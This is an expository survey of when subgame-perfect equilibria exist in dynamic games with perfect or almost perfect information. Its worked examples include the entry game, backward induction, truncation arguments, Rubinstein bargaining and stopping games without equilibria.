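# When subgame-perfect equilibria exist in dynamic games with perfect or almost perfect information

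## Dynamic games, subgame-perfect equilibrium and the finite case

A dynamic game models a situation in which several decision makers act in stages and can adapt later choices to earlier ones. Examples include wage bargaining, a firm's entry into a market, a vote in several rounds and chess. The usual solution concept for such games is the subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), which gives every player a complete plan of action such that, after any sequence of events, no player can gain by changing only their own plan. This requirement also covers sequences that would never occur if everyone kept to the plans, which rules out empty threats.

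Subgame-perfect equilibrium can be used to predict or recommend play only if at least one such equilibrium exists. A finite game, which has a limited number of stages and of options at each stage, always has one, and a mechanical procedure can find it. Many games that economists care about are not finite, because a price or an offer can be any number in a range, or because a relationship between two firms may have no known last day. For those games, existence depends on conditions that took decades to work out, and some ordinary-looking examples have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

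### Players, histories and information

A dynamic game has active players and sometimes a passive player, Nature. The active players have payoffs, which are numbers that rank the game's possible outcomes, and each tries to maximize their own expected payoff. Nature has no payoff, and its moves follow a known probability rule, such as the roll of a die. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, call Nature player 0 and include its moves in the record of the game along with everyone else's.

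That record, called the history, lists all moves so far, including chance moves, and is empty at the start. Payoffs depend on the complete history, not just the final position, so two routes to the same position may give different payoffs.

A strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to every history at which the player has a move. The choice may be a pure action, which the player takes with certainty, or a mixed action, which is a lottery over the available actions. The rule also covers histories that the player's own strategy makes impossible, and subgame perfection depends on this. For example, a chess player who always opens with the queen's pawn still needs a plan for every line that begins with the king's pawn.

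With perfect information, players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. Chess is an example, and so is backgammon, where Nature also moves by rolling dice that both players see. With almost perfect information, several players may move simultaneously within a stage, but everyone sees all the moves of earlier stages. An example is two petrol stations on the same road that post their prices at six every morning, each knowing every price up to yesterday's but not the other's price for today. Poker belongs to neither class, because each player holds cards that the others have not seen. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a lecture course at Toronto, calls the simultaneous kind games with "perfect information and simultaneous moves", while Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, calls them "multi-stage games with observed actions".

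A subgame is what remains of the game after a given history, treated as a game itself. The whole game is a subgame because it is what remains after the empty history. On the petrol road, a new subgame begins every morning. None begins between the two postings, even if one manager posts first, because the second does not know what the first has done.

### An empty threat

In Osborne's market-entry game, a challenger decides whether to enter or stay out. If the challenger enters, the incumbent decides whether to acquiesce or fight. Each cell below lists the challenger's payoff and then the incumbent's.

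| | Incumbent plans to acquiesce | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Challenger goes in | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that, judged from the start of the game, no player gains by deviating alone. Entry followed by acquiescence is a Nash equilibrium because the challenger gets 2 and would get 1 by staying out, while the incumbent gets 1 and would get 0 by fighting.

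In another equilibrium, the challenger stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. Given that plan, the challenger would get 0 by entering and gets 1 by staying out. If the challenger stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned to do after entry, so planning to fight does not lower its payoff. The incumbent can also plan to fight with any probability of at least one half, since the challenger's expected payoff from entry is then at most 1.

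Suppose the challenger enters. The incumbent then gets 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, but its plan is to fight. An incumbent who cares only about these payoffs would not carry out that plan, and a challenger who sees this will enter. According to Slantchev, Reinhard Selten was the first to argue, in 1965, that some Nash equilibria are more reasonable than others for this sort of reason. Subgame perfection rules out the equilibrium with the plan to fight, because it also requires a Nash equilibrium in the subgame that follows entry, and fighting is not one. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the challenger to enter and the incumbent to acquiesce.

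The incumbent in this game cannot commit to fighting. Osborne removes the option to acquiesce and solves the game again. The challenger now stays out, and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1. So a player can gain from having fewer options, provided the other side knows it. In the original game the incumbent can still acquiesce, so an equilibrium in which the threat of a fight keeps the challenger out assumes a commitment that the rules do not provide.

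For the formal definition, write f for a strategy profile, that is, one strategy for every active player, and f₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. Let Uᵢ(f | h) be the payoff that player i can expect once the game has reached history h, if everyone follows f from there on. This is player i's continuation payoff. The profile f is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

Uᵢ(f | h) ≥ Uᵢ(gᵢ, f₋ᵢ | h)

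for every player i, every history h and every alternative strategy gᵢ. A Nash equilibrium needs the inequality only at the empty history. Every SPE is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the two concepts can come apart only at histories that the equilibrium itself reaches with probability zero. If a Nash equilibrium in a finite game gives every history a positive chance, a bad plan anywhere would already have shown up as a loss at the start.

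Selten at first called such equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he judged that use of the word premature, reserved "perfect" for a stricter concept, and renamed the older one "subgame perfect".

### Backward induction

Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* describes games in which players take turns, each has finitely many moves to choose from, every play ends, and everyone knows all the moves so far. We can find an SPE in such a game by starting at the end and working backward.

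Slantchev has an example with three moves. Player 1 can escalate a dispute or leave it alone, in which case both get 0. If player 1 escalates, player 2 can yield, which gives player 1 10 and player 2 −10, or resist. If player 2 resists, player 1 can attack, which gives each player −15, or back down, which gives player 1 −10 and player 2 10.

The solution starts at that last decision, where player 1 backs down because −10 is better than −15. The payoffs (−10, 10) then replace the decision. Player 2 now chooses between −10 from yielding and 10 from resisting, and so resists. At the beginning, player 1 therefore gets −10 from escalating and 0 from leaving things alone, and so does not escalate. The SPE consists of all three choices: player 1 does not escalate but would back down at the last decision, and player 2 would resist.

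On this path, player 1 leaves things alone because of a decision two moves later that is never reached. If strategies did not specify actions at unreached histories, we could not explain the opening move. The game has two other Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, player 1 escalates and plans to attack, and player 2 yields to the threat. In the other, player 1 leaves things alone but still plans to attack, and player 2 plans to resist. In both, player 1 plans an attack that it would not want to carry out.

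The same procedure works on any finite tree. Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, states the result, which goes back to Harold Kuhn in 1953, that every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) in pure strategies. The proof is by induction on the length of the game. A game of length one is a single decision among finitely many options, so it has a best option. Suppose that every game of at most k moves has an SPE, and take a game that can last k + 1 moves. Each opening move leads to a subgame of at most k moves, which has an SPE by assumption. Fix one SPE for each subgame. The opening player then chooses a move that leads to their largest continuation payoff. If Nature moves first instead, each player's payoff is the average of their continuation payoffs, weighted by the known probabilities of Nature's moves.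 Osborne states the theorem with chance moves included.

The procedure compares single moves, but the definition of an SPE allows a player to deviate at many histories at once, so we must also rule out a combination of changes that pays when no single change does. Suppose some combination did pay. From any of the latest points where it departs from the plan, the player changes only one move, and the procedure has already chosen the best move there, so reverting to the plan loses nothing. The same argument then applies to the next latest departures. After finitely many steps, the player is back at the original plan without having lost anything, which contradicts the supposed gain. This is the one-deviation property: in a game with a finite horizon, a profile is an SPE exactly when no player can gain by changing a single move at a single history.

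When a player is indifferent between two moves, backward induction can select either. Different selections may lead to different equilibria, but in a finite game every selection leads to one. With continuous choices, some selections can leave an earlier player without an optimal move.

In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess into English and found that it does not use backward induction, though game theorists often trace the method to it. For example, He and Sun cite the paper as an early result on backward induction, and Slantchev describes Zermelo as starting from the next-to-last positions and working up the tree. Zermelo did not assume that play must end, since he ignored the stopping rules of chess and counted endless play as a draw. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player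 in a winning position needs to force the win. His answer was no more than the number of possible positions, because a player who would win after reaching the same position twice could make the move from the second visit at the first and skip the moves between.

Dénes Kőnig pointed out in the 1920s that this argument has a gap, because Black need not play the same way at both visits. Zermelo also did not fully prove what is now called Zermelo's theorem, that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, concludes that the theorem follows from the claims in the 1913 paper but that the arguments for them are incomplete, and credits László Kalmár with a proof at the end of the 1920s for a much wider class of games. According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be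 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with the method.

### When several players move at once

When two players move simultaneously in the last stage, comparing options one by one no longer works, because each player's best action depends on what the other does. Selten's version of the procedure is to find a Nash equilibrium of each game that can arise in the last stage, replace that game with the equilibrium's expected payoffs, and repeat with the remaining game, which is one stage shorter.

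Slantchev works through an example from a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In the second-to-last stage, player 2 can end the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or continue to the last stage. There, both players move at once. Player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses C or D, and the payoffs (player 1's first) are as follows.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
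| B | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

No pair of pure actions is an equilibrium here. Player 1 wants to match A with C and B with D, and player 2 wants the opposite, so in every cell one of them would gain by switching. There is an equilibrium in mixed actions. Let p be the probability with which player 1 chooses A. Player 2 then expects −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p from C and 4p − 2 from D. If these differed, player 2 would choose the better action for certain and player 1's best response would also be a pure action, but no pure pair is an equilibrium. They must therefore be equal, which gives p = ½. By the same calculation, player 2 must choose C with probability ½. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.

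We can therefore replace the second stage with the payoffs (0, 0). Player 2 gets 1 from ending the game and 0 from continuing, so player 2 ends it. Continuing would make sense only if player 2 expected to guess player 1's action correctly at least three times in four, since 2 × ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1. But player 1 picks at random with equal odds, so any guess is right only half the time.

The full example adds a first stage, in which player 1 can stop the game at (2, 2) or hand the move to player 2. Player 1 expects player 2 to end the game at (3, 1), so player 1 hands over the move. The whole game has four Nash equilibria in pure strategies, and in all of them player 1 stops at once because player 2 plans to go on to the guessing stage with a fixed choice of C or D. None of the four is subgame perfect, because the guessing stage is a subgame with no equilibrium in pure actions.

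This is why pure strategies suffice when players move one at a time but may not when several move together. A player who moves alone and knows the continuation payoff of each of finitely many actions can choose the action with the highest payoff, which is at least as good as any lottery over the actions. When players move simultaneously, each player's payoffs depend on the others' choices, and sometimes the only equilibrium is one in which they choose by lottery. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* proves that at least one equilibrium, possibly in lotteries, always exists when each of the n players has finitely many actions. Selten's procedure applies this theorem once at every history.

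A stage game can also have several equilibria, and which one the players would choose affects earlier decisions. In another of Osborne's examples, player 1 either stays at home with a book, which gives payoffs (2, 2), or goes to a concert, where players 1 and 2 simultaneously choose between B and S. The payoffs are (3, 1) if both choose B, (1, 3) if both choose S, and (0, 0) otherwise. In one SPE, player 1 goes to the concert because both players would choose B there. In another, player 1 stays at home because both would choose S. Player 1 also stays at home in a third SPE, in which the players would use the concert stage's mixed equilibrium, with an expected payoff of ¾ each.

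The subgame after "concert" therefore has three possible equilibrium payoff pairs: (3, 1), (1, 3) and (¾, ¾). The rule that assigns to each history the set of payoffs its subgame's equilibria can give is the equilibrium payoff correspondence. In a finite game one can pick any member of the set at each history and carry on. (Osborne does doubt that every pick is equally sensible. If player 1 gives up a sure 2 to go to the concert, player 2 might well infer that player 1 intends to play B, in which case the equilibrium with the book looks shaky. That is an argument about which equilibrium to expect, and existence is unaffected.)

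He and Sun credit Selten's 1965 paper with showing that an SPE exists in games with simultaneous moves and finitely many actions and stages. His later article also covers hidden moves. Every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has an equilibrium that is perfect in his stricter sense, and any such equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

### Where the argument needs finiteness

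The procedure starts at the last stage, so the game must have one. In an example from Osborne, a single player chooses at each turn whether to stop or continue. Stopping at turn n gives a payoff of n, and never stopping gives 0. Stopping at any turn is worse than stopping one turn later, and never stopping is worst of all. No plan is optimal, so the game has no equilibrium of any kind, even though the player has only two actions at each turn.

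Each player must also have a best option at every decision. Suppose a single player chooses a number x that is at least 0 and strictly less than 1, and receives x. This game has one stage and no uncertainty, but it has no equilibrium. Whatever x the player chooses, the number halfway between x and 1 is also available and gives a higher payoff. Lotteries do not help, because any lottery over these numbers has an expected value below 1, and some available number exceeds it. Choosing 0.999 brings the player within 0.001 of the upper bound, but an equilibrium requires a choice that no other choice improves on.

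Osborne then lets the same player choose at the start between taking 2, which ends the game, and going on to choose x. Taking 2 is clearly optimal, and combined with any plan for x it is a Nash equilibrium. The game still has no SPE, because an SPE requires an optimal plan in every subgame, including the one where the player chooses x, and no plan is optimal there. So a game with an obvious outcome can lack an SPE because of a subgame that would never be reached. This may seem too strict, but the same requirement ruled out the incumbent's threat, and it is hard to drop the requirement without readmitting that threat.

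Finally, where players move simultaneously, every stage game must have an equilibrium, and Nash's theorem guarantees this only when there are finitely many actions. Suppose two players each write down a whole number, and the higher number wins a prize of 1, which they split if the numbers are equal. Against any strategy of the opponent, pure or mixed, a player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, each player's expected payoff would therefore have to be 1, but the two payoffs always sum to 1, so no equilibrium exists.

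Allowing x = 1 gives the player choosing x a best choice. More generally, a continuous payoff on a closed and bounded interval always has a maximum. This is enough for a single decision, but not for a game with several stages, where an early mover maximizes a continuation payoff that depends on how others will respond later. The continuation payoff can jump at a point where a later player is indifferent, so the early mover may have no best choice even if every player chooses from a closed and bounded interval and every payoff in the original description of the game is continuous.

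According to He and Sun, Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1983 that infinite-horizon games still have a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) when the number of actions is finite and payoffs are continuous at infinity, which means roughly that the distant future matters little. Existence is harder to guarantee with continuous choices. A 1995 paper by Harris and colleagues contains a two-stage game that has no SPE, even though only two players move in each stage and just one player has a continuous choice. The existence question is which conditions on the horizon, the payoffs, the choice sets, the timing of moves and the role of chance guarantee an SPE when backward induction has no last stage to start from, or when a best choice may not exist at every step back.

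## Infinite horizons when the distant future matters little

Backward induction cannot start in a game with no last stage. An alternative is to cut the game off at a distant stage, solve the resulting finite game, and use the solution as an approximation for the infinite game. The approximation is good if play after that stage can change payoffs only slightly. Fudenberg and Levine's *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (1983, reprinted 2008) uses this idea to study whether subgame-perfect equilibria exist in infinite games and how they relate to the equilibria of long finite games.

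### Continuity at infinity

Take two complete histories that agree in the first T stages and may differ in any way afterwards. Let w(T) be the largest payoff difference that any player can see between two such histories:

w(T) = sup |uᵢ(h) − uᵢ(h′)|,

where uᵢ(h) is player i's payoff from the complete history h, and the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all players and all such pairs of histories. A game is continuous at infinity if w(T) tends to zero as T grows. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, defines the condition in this way. Every finite game satisfies it, because w(T) is zero once T reaches the last stage.

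The usual reason for the condition to hold in an infinite game is discounting. Suppose that each player receives a payoff between 0 and 1 in every stage, and that a payoff one stage later is worth 0.9 times as much. The number 0.9 is the discount factor, δ. If rₜ is the payoff in stage t, the player's payoff from the whole game is the weighted average

(1 − δ)(r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …).

The weights after the first T stages add up to δᵀ, so w(T) is at most 0.9ᵀ. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097, all the stages after the first 44 together are worth less than 0.01. The same accuracy requires a longer horizon when players are more patient, such as 459 stages with a discount factor of 0.99.

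Discounting makes the distant future matter little if stage payoffs are bounded. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that stage payoffs that grow fast enough can make later stages worth more than earlier ones even after discounting. Without discounting, even small stage payoffs can add up. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, describe a dollar auction in which two players take turns to bid or quit, every bid costs ten cents, and a player who quits leaves the dollar to the other. If neither ever quits, both lose an infinite amount, so w(T) is infinite for every T.

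### Why an equilibrium exists

If a game is continuous at infinity and has finitely many players with finitely many actions at each stage, it has an SPE, possibly in mixed actions. The proof is to solve longer and longer truncations of the game and take a limit of their equilibria.

We truncate the game after T stages by fixing a default action for every player at every later history, such as the first action on some list. The players then have only finitely many decisions to make, so Selten's procedure finds an SPE of the truncated game. Together, this equilibrium and the default actions form a complete plan fᵀ for the infinite game.

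In the infinite game, no player can gain more than w(T) by deviating from fᵀ. A deviation that continues forever and a shortened version that returns to the default actions after stage T produce the same probability distribution over the first T stages, so their payoffs differ by at most w(T). The shortened deviation gains nothing because fᵀ is an SPE of the truncated game, so the full deviation gains at most w(T). The bound also holds at histories longer than T stages, since all continuations of such a history agree in the first T stages.

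Some subsequence of the plans f¹, f², f³, … converges at every history, even if the full sequence does not converge as the horizon grows. A mixed action is a list of probabilities, one for each of finitely many actions, and every infinite sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence. There are finitely many histories of each length, so we can number all the finite histories. We choose a subsequence of plans that converges at history 1, then a subsequence of that one that converges at history 2, and so on. We then form a new sequence from the first plan of the first subsequence, the second plan of the second, and so on. This sequence converges at every history, and we call its limit f.

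It remains to show that f is an SPE. Suppose some player could gain γ > 0 by deviating from f at some history. Over any fixed number of stages, the probabilities of the finitely many possible histories converge to their probabilities under f, and later stages hardly affect payoffs. Far enough along the sequence, the player's payoff from following the plan is therefore within γ/4 of its value under f, and so is the payoff from the deviation. The possible gain from deviating there is also below γ/4, because w(T) tends to zero. The gain under f can then be at most 3γ/4, which contradicts the assumed gain of γ. Mailath and colleagues use the same division into quarters in their version of Fudenberg and Levine's limit argument.

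When players move one at a time, each fᵀ can consist of pure actions only. A sequence of pure actions from a finite set converges only if it eventually stops changing, so the limit is also a pure plan.

*On Games of Perfect Information* (Carmona, 2003) shows that an approximate equilibrium still exists when action sets are infinite and a player may have no best action. The result assumes that players move one at a time, payoffs are bounded and the game is continuous at infinity. Carmona rounds payoffs down to multiples of a small unit and makes them depend only on the first k stages. The rounded payoffs take finitely many values, so a best action exists at every history and backward induction works. Because these changes to the payoffs are small, the solution is nearly an equilibrium of the original game.

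An exact equilibrium may still not exist. In the earlier game where a player chooses a number x below 1 and receives x, this method gives a choice such as 0.999. Finer rounding gives choices closer to 1, but their limit, 1, is not available. With finitely many actions, the limit of the players' choices is always available.

### Near-equilibria and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A strategy profile f is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, or ε-SPE, if

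Uᵢ(f | h) ≥ Uᵢ(gᵢ, f₋ᵢ | h) − ε

for every player i, every history h and every alternative strategy gᵢ. No player can then gain more than ε by deviating alone in any subgame. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014), in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*, give two reasons to take such profiles seriously: players may forgo a small gain for the sake of stability, and the payoffs in a model are often only approximations, so a gain below the margin of error is weak grounds for predicting a deviation.

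In these terms, fᵀ is a w(T)-SPE of the infinite game. Fudenberg and Levine also showed that a profile is an SPE of the infinite game exactly when it is a limit of ε-SPE of truncated games, as the horizon grows without bound and ε shrinks to zero. Every SPE is such a limit because cutting it off after T stages changes the payoff from following it, and the payoff from any deviation, by at most w(T) each. A player who could not gain by deviating in the infinite game can therefore gain at most 2w(T) by deviating in the truncated game.

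The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why we need ε here. Mailath and colleagues use these payoffs for each round, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the last round of a truncated game, both players defect, because defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round changes this, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The only SPE of a truncated game of any length is therefore to defect in every round, and the limit of these equilibria is to defect forever.

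That is an SPE of the infinite game, but there are others. Suppose both players use a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever gives each player a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A player who defects gets 3 at once and at most 0 in every later round, so defecting gives a lower total. The folk theorem describes how wide the range of equilibrium payoffs in a repeated game can be.

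If the game ends after round 44, with rounds numbered from 0, the trigger strategies are no longer an exact equilibrium, because a player can defect in round 44 without being punished. This gains 1 in that round, which is worth 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, at the start of the game. Earlier defections are still unprofitable. The trigger strategies are therefore an ε-SPE of the truncated game for ε = 0.01, and a longer game allows a smaller ε. Solving the truncated games exactly would not find these strategies, however long the games are.

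This works only if we measure ε in payoffs discounted to the start of the game. Measured in round 44, the player's gain from deviating is 1. Mailath and colleagues call these two measures ex ante and contemporaneous. They show that under the contemporaneous measure, if ε is below 1, the only ε-SPE of the finite game is to defect in every round, however long the game is. They also show that a profile that passes only the ex ante test may not be an SPE of any game with nearly the same stage payoffs. We can therefore reliably use ex ante near-equilibria to find the equilibria of the infinite game, but they are a poor reason to expect cooperation in the last round of a long finite game.

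Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, call this gap between theory and intuition the "finite horizon paradox". They argue that people cannot tell a very large number from the next one, and they replace the standard number system with one that treats some huge numbers as indistinguishable. Fudenberg and Levine instead keep ordinary numbers and relax the requirement that players optimize exactly.

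### Checking one deviation at a time

In an infinite game, a player can deviate at infinitely many histories, so checking every deviation from a proposed equilibrium is impractical. If the game is continuous at infinity, checking single deviations is enough, as it is in finite games. A profile in such a game is an SPE exactly when no player can gain by changing one action at one history and following the profile everywhere else. This is called the one-shot deviation principle, and Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the study of how a single decision maker should plan over time.

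An SPE passes this test by definition. For the converse, suppose that a profile passes but that some player can still gain ε > 0 at some history through a more complicated deviation. Choose T large enough that w(T) is below ε/2, and have the player return to the original plan after stage T. This reduces the gain by less than ε/2, so the shortened deviation still gains more than ε/2. But it changes actions in only finitely many stages, so by the argument for finite games, it cannot be profitable when no single change is. Manea notes that the proof also covers infinite action sets.

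The test requires only two comparisons for the trigger strategies. If nobody has defected, following the plan is worth 20 and defecting once is worth 3, since the plan then calls for defection forever. If someone has defected, following the plan is worth 0 and cooperating once is worth −1. No single change raises a player's payoff at any history, so the strategies are an SPE.

The principle can fail without continuity at infinity. Suppose one player decides at every stage whether to stop or continue, and gets 0 from stopping at any stage and 1 from never stopping. Consider the plan to stop at every opportunity. Changing any finite number of decisions at most delays the stop, so the payoff stays at 0. The plan therefore passes the one-shot test, but it is not optimal, because never stopping gives 1. Ray (2006) has a similar example in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, where the player must choose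 a particular one of two actions infinitely often to get 1.

Sometimes every deviation at a single stage makes the player worse off. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) gives an example in which player 1 can stop the game at odd stages and player 2 at even ones. Stopping at stage t gives both players −1/t if t is odd and 1/t if t is even, and both get 1 if nobody ever stops. Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops, so the game ends at stage 2 and each gets ½. If player 1 stopped at some stage, the payoff would be negative instead of positive. If player 2 waited once, the game would end two stages later with a smaller payoff. But player 2 could get 1 by never stopping.

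In both examples, the payoff from endless play is higher than the limit of the payoffs from longer and longer finite play. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that, in games of perfect information without chance moves, the principle holds as long as there are no such upward jumps, a property called lower semicontinuity. It still holds when the payoff jumps down, as in Osborne's game, where stopping at turn n yields n and never stopping yields 0. Every plan in that game can be improved by a single change, so none passes the test. This is the correct result because the game has no equilibrium, and the principle concerns how to recognize an equilibrium, not whether one exists. The principle also needs no continuity condition if each player moves only finitely often, even when the game goes on forever with new players.

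### Bargaining with alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studies two players who must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the player who rejected proposes next, and they alternate until someone accepts. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9, so each round of delay reduces the value of any share by a tenth.

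First allow only T proposals, with nothing for either player if they all fail. Let x(T) be the first proposer's share. With a single proposal, the responder has nothing to gain from refusing, so the proposer takes everything and x(1) = 1. With T proposals, a responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a game with T − 1 proposals. That position is worth x(T − 1) in the next round and 0.9x(T − 1) now. The first proposer offers exactly this amount, the responder accepts, and

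x(T) = 1 − 0.9x(T − 1).

| Proposals allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 44 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's share | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.837 | 0.521 | 0.531 |

In a short game, the player who would make the last proposal has most of the power, so the first proposer's share swings up and down as T changes. This effect weakens as the game gets longer. The equation's solution is x(T) = (1 − (−0.9)ᵀ)/1.9, which tends to 1/1.9, or about 0.526, as T grows.

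The existence theorem for finitely many actions does not cover this game, because a proposal can be any division. But the one-shot deviation principle applies, and we can use it to check the limit. Suppose that each proposer always asks for 10/19, which equals 1/1.9, and each responder accepts any offer of at least 9/19. A responder who refuses gets 10/19 one round later, worth 0.9 × 10/19 = 9/19 now, so it is optimal to accept exactly those offers. A proposer who asks for more is refused and gets 9/19 one round later, worth 8.1/19 now, less than 10/19. Asking for less is also worse. No single deviation raises a player's payoff, so the strategies form an SPE.

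The shares from the truncated games also show that no other division can result from an SPE of the infinite game. The first proposer can get at most 1. Refusing is therefore worth at most 0.9 to the responder in present value, so the responder will accept anything above that, which guarantees the proposer at least 0.1. Since a responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, refusing is worth at least 0.09, so the first proposer can get at most 0.91. The next step raises the lower bound to 0.181. The values of x(T) in the table are these bounds, upper for odd T and lower for even T, and they converge to 10/19. Manea uses the same argument to prove uniqueness for a more general version of the game, in which the players may also differ in patience.

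## Infinite horizons when the distant future decides the payoff

In some infinite games, even the first million moves give no information about the payoffs. The payoffs may depend on whether somebody ever gives in, whether an event keeps recurring, or how well a player does on average in the long run. Continuity at infinity then fails. Solutions of longer and longer truncated games may not lead to an equilibrium, because the default actions after the cut-off can determine the whole payoff. The games discussed here have perfect information, no chance moves and, in most cases, finitely many actions at each history.

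In a one-player example from Flesch and colleagues, the player chooses in each period t = 1, 2, 3, … whether to stop or continue. Stopping in period t gives 1 − 1/t, and never stopping gives 0. As in Osborne's stopping game, waiting one more period is always better than stopping now, so there is no Nash equilibrium. But here the payoffs never exceed 1, so the player can come close to the best possible result. One way is to plan to continue before period 100 and to stop in period 100 and every later period. This plan gives 0.99 at the start and at least 0.99 in every later subgame, so it is a 0.01-SPE because no deviation gains more than 0.01.

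A smaller ε requires a longer wait, and the limit of these plans is never to stop, which gives the lowest payoff in the game. Under continuity at infinity, a limit of near-equilibria is an equilibrium, but here the payoff drops from almost 1 to 0 in the limit.

In *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, Le Roux and Pauly (2014) link this pattern to the absence of exact Nash equilibria. The pattern is present when a player could leave a complete history at later and later points, each time for a better outcome than the last, and staying on that history forever is not better than all of those outcomes. For a very wide class of payoffs, they prove that a game is free of the pattern exactly when every game formed by deleting some of its branches, with finitely many actions left at each history, has a Nash equilibrium.

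### Nash equilibria and their punishments

The wide class consists of Borel payoffs. A set of complete histories is open if, for every history in the set, finitely many moves are enough to guarantee that it belongs. For example, the histories in which Alice stops at some point form an open set. Borel sets are those we can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A payoff function is Borel if, for every number c, the histories with payoff above c form a Borel set. Payoffs that depend on whether an event happens infinitely often, or on a long-run average, are usually Borel.

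Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the 1980s that every game of perfect information with bounded Borel payoffs has an ε-Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, for every ε > 0. *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs* (Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan, 2018) describes the construction. It uses a game Gᵢ for each player i, in which i tries to maximize their own payoff and everyone else tries to minimize it. A 1975 theorem of Donald Martin implies that Gᵢ has a value. Player i can guarantee this payoff, and the others can keep i from getting more, each up to an arbitrarily small error.

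Each player i starts with a strategy that is within ε/2 of optimal in their own game Gᵢ. If player i deviates at a history from which Gᵢ has value v, the other players switch to a strategy that holds i's payoff to at most v + ε/2. Provided i's original strategy is also within ε/2 of optimal from that history, keeping to it would give i at least v − ε/2, so deviating gains i at most ε.

The punishers in this construction ignore their own payoffs. Keeping player i's payoff low may greatly reduce theirs, and once player i has deviated they may prefer not to punish. The incumbent's threat to fight has the same problem. Le Roux (2015), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, quotes Mertens's remark that "Subgame perfectness is a completely different issue".

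The problem disappears in a two-player zero-sum game, where hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. Le Roux and Pauly prove that every such game with bounded Borel payoffs has an ε-SPE. They round the payoffs to finitely many values and show that the rounded game has an exact SPE, which is an ε-SPE of the original.

### A stopping game that needs a lottery

*Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games* (Vieille and Solan, 2003) studies games in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. In Flesch and colleagues' version of Vieille and Solan's example, Alice moves in periods 0, 2, 4, … and Bob in periods 1, 3, 5, …. The game ends when either player stops.

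| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | −1 | 2 |
| Bob stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

Alice would most like the game to go on forever, but she would rather stop it herself than have Bob stop it. Bob wants Alice to stop the game, but he would rather stop it himself than have it go on forever.

The game has no SPE in pure strategies. Suppose there were one. Somebody must stop in every subgame, because if play were endless, Bob would get 0 and could get 1 by stopping at his next turn. If Bob planned to stop in some period, Alice would stop just before him to get −1 instead of −2. So from any of Alice's turns, the next player to stop is Alice. Bob then gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping, so he never stops. But then Alice gets 0 by continuing forever and −1 by stopping, so she would never stop either, which is a contradiction.

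The game also has no pure ε-SPE for any ε below 1. Every payoff under pure strategies is a whole number, so any profitable change from one pure plan to another gains at least 1. Such an ε-SPE would therefore be an exact SPE, and the game has none.

A lottery solves the problem. Suppose Alice stops at every turn and Bob stops with probability ε at each of his. If Alice continues forever, Bob will eventually stop with probability 1, and she will get −2. If she continues for a while and then stops, her expected payoff lies between −2 and −1. Stopping at once is therefore optimal for her. At each of his turns, Bob expects

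ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 2 = 2 − ε,

and he could get 2 by continuing for certain. He can gain only ε, so the profile is an ε-SPE.

With ε = 0.01, Bob has a 37 percent chance of not stopping within 100 turns, so Alice can expect to delay for a long time but not forever. As ε shrinks to zero, Bob's plan converges to never stopping, and Alice's payoff from endless delay jumps from −2 to 0, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

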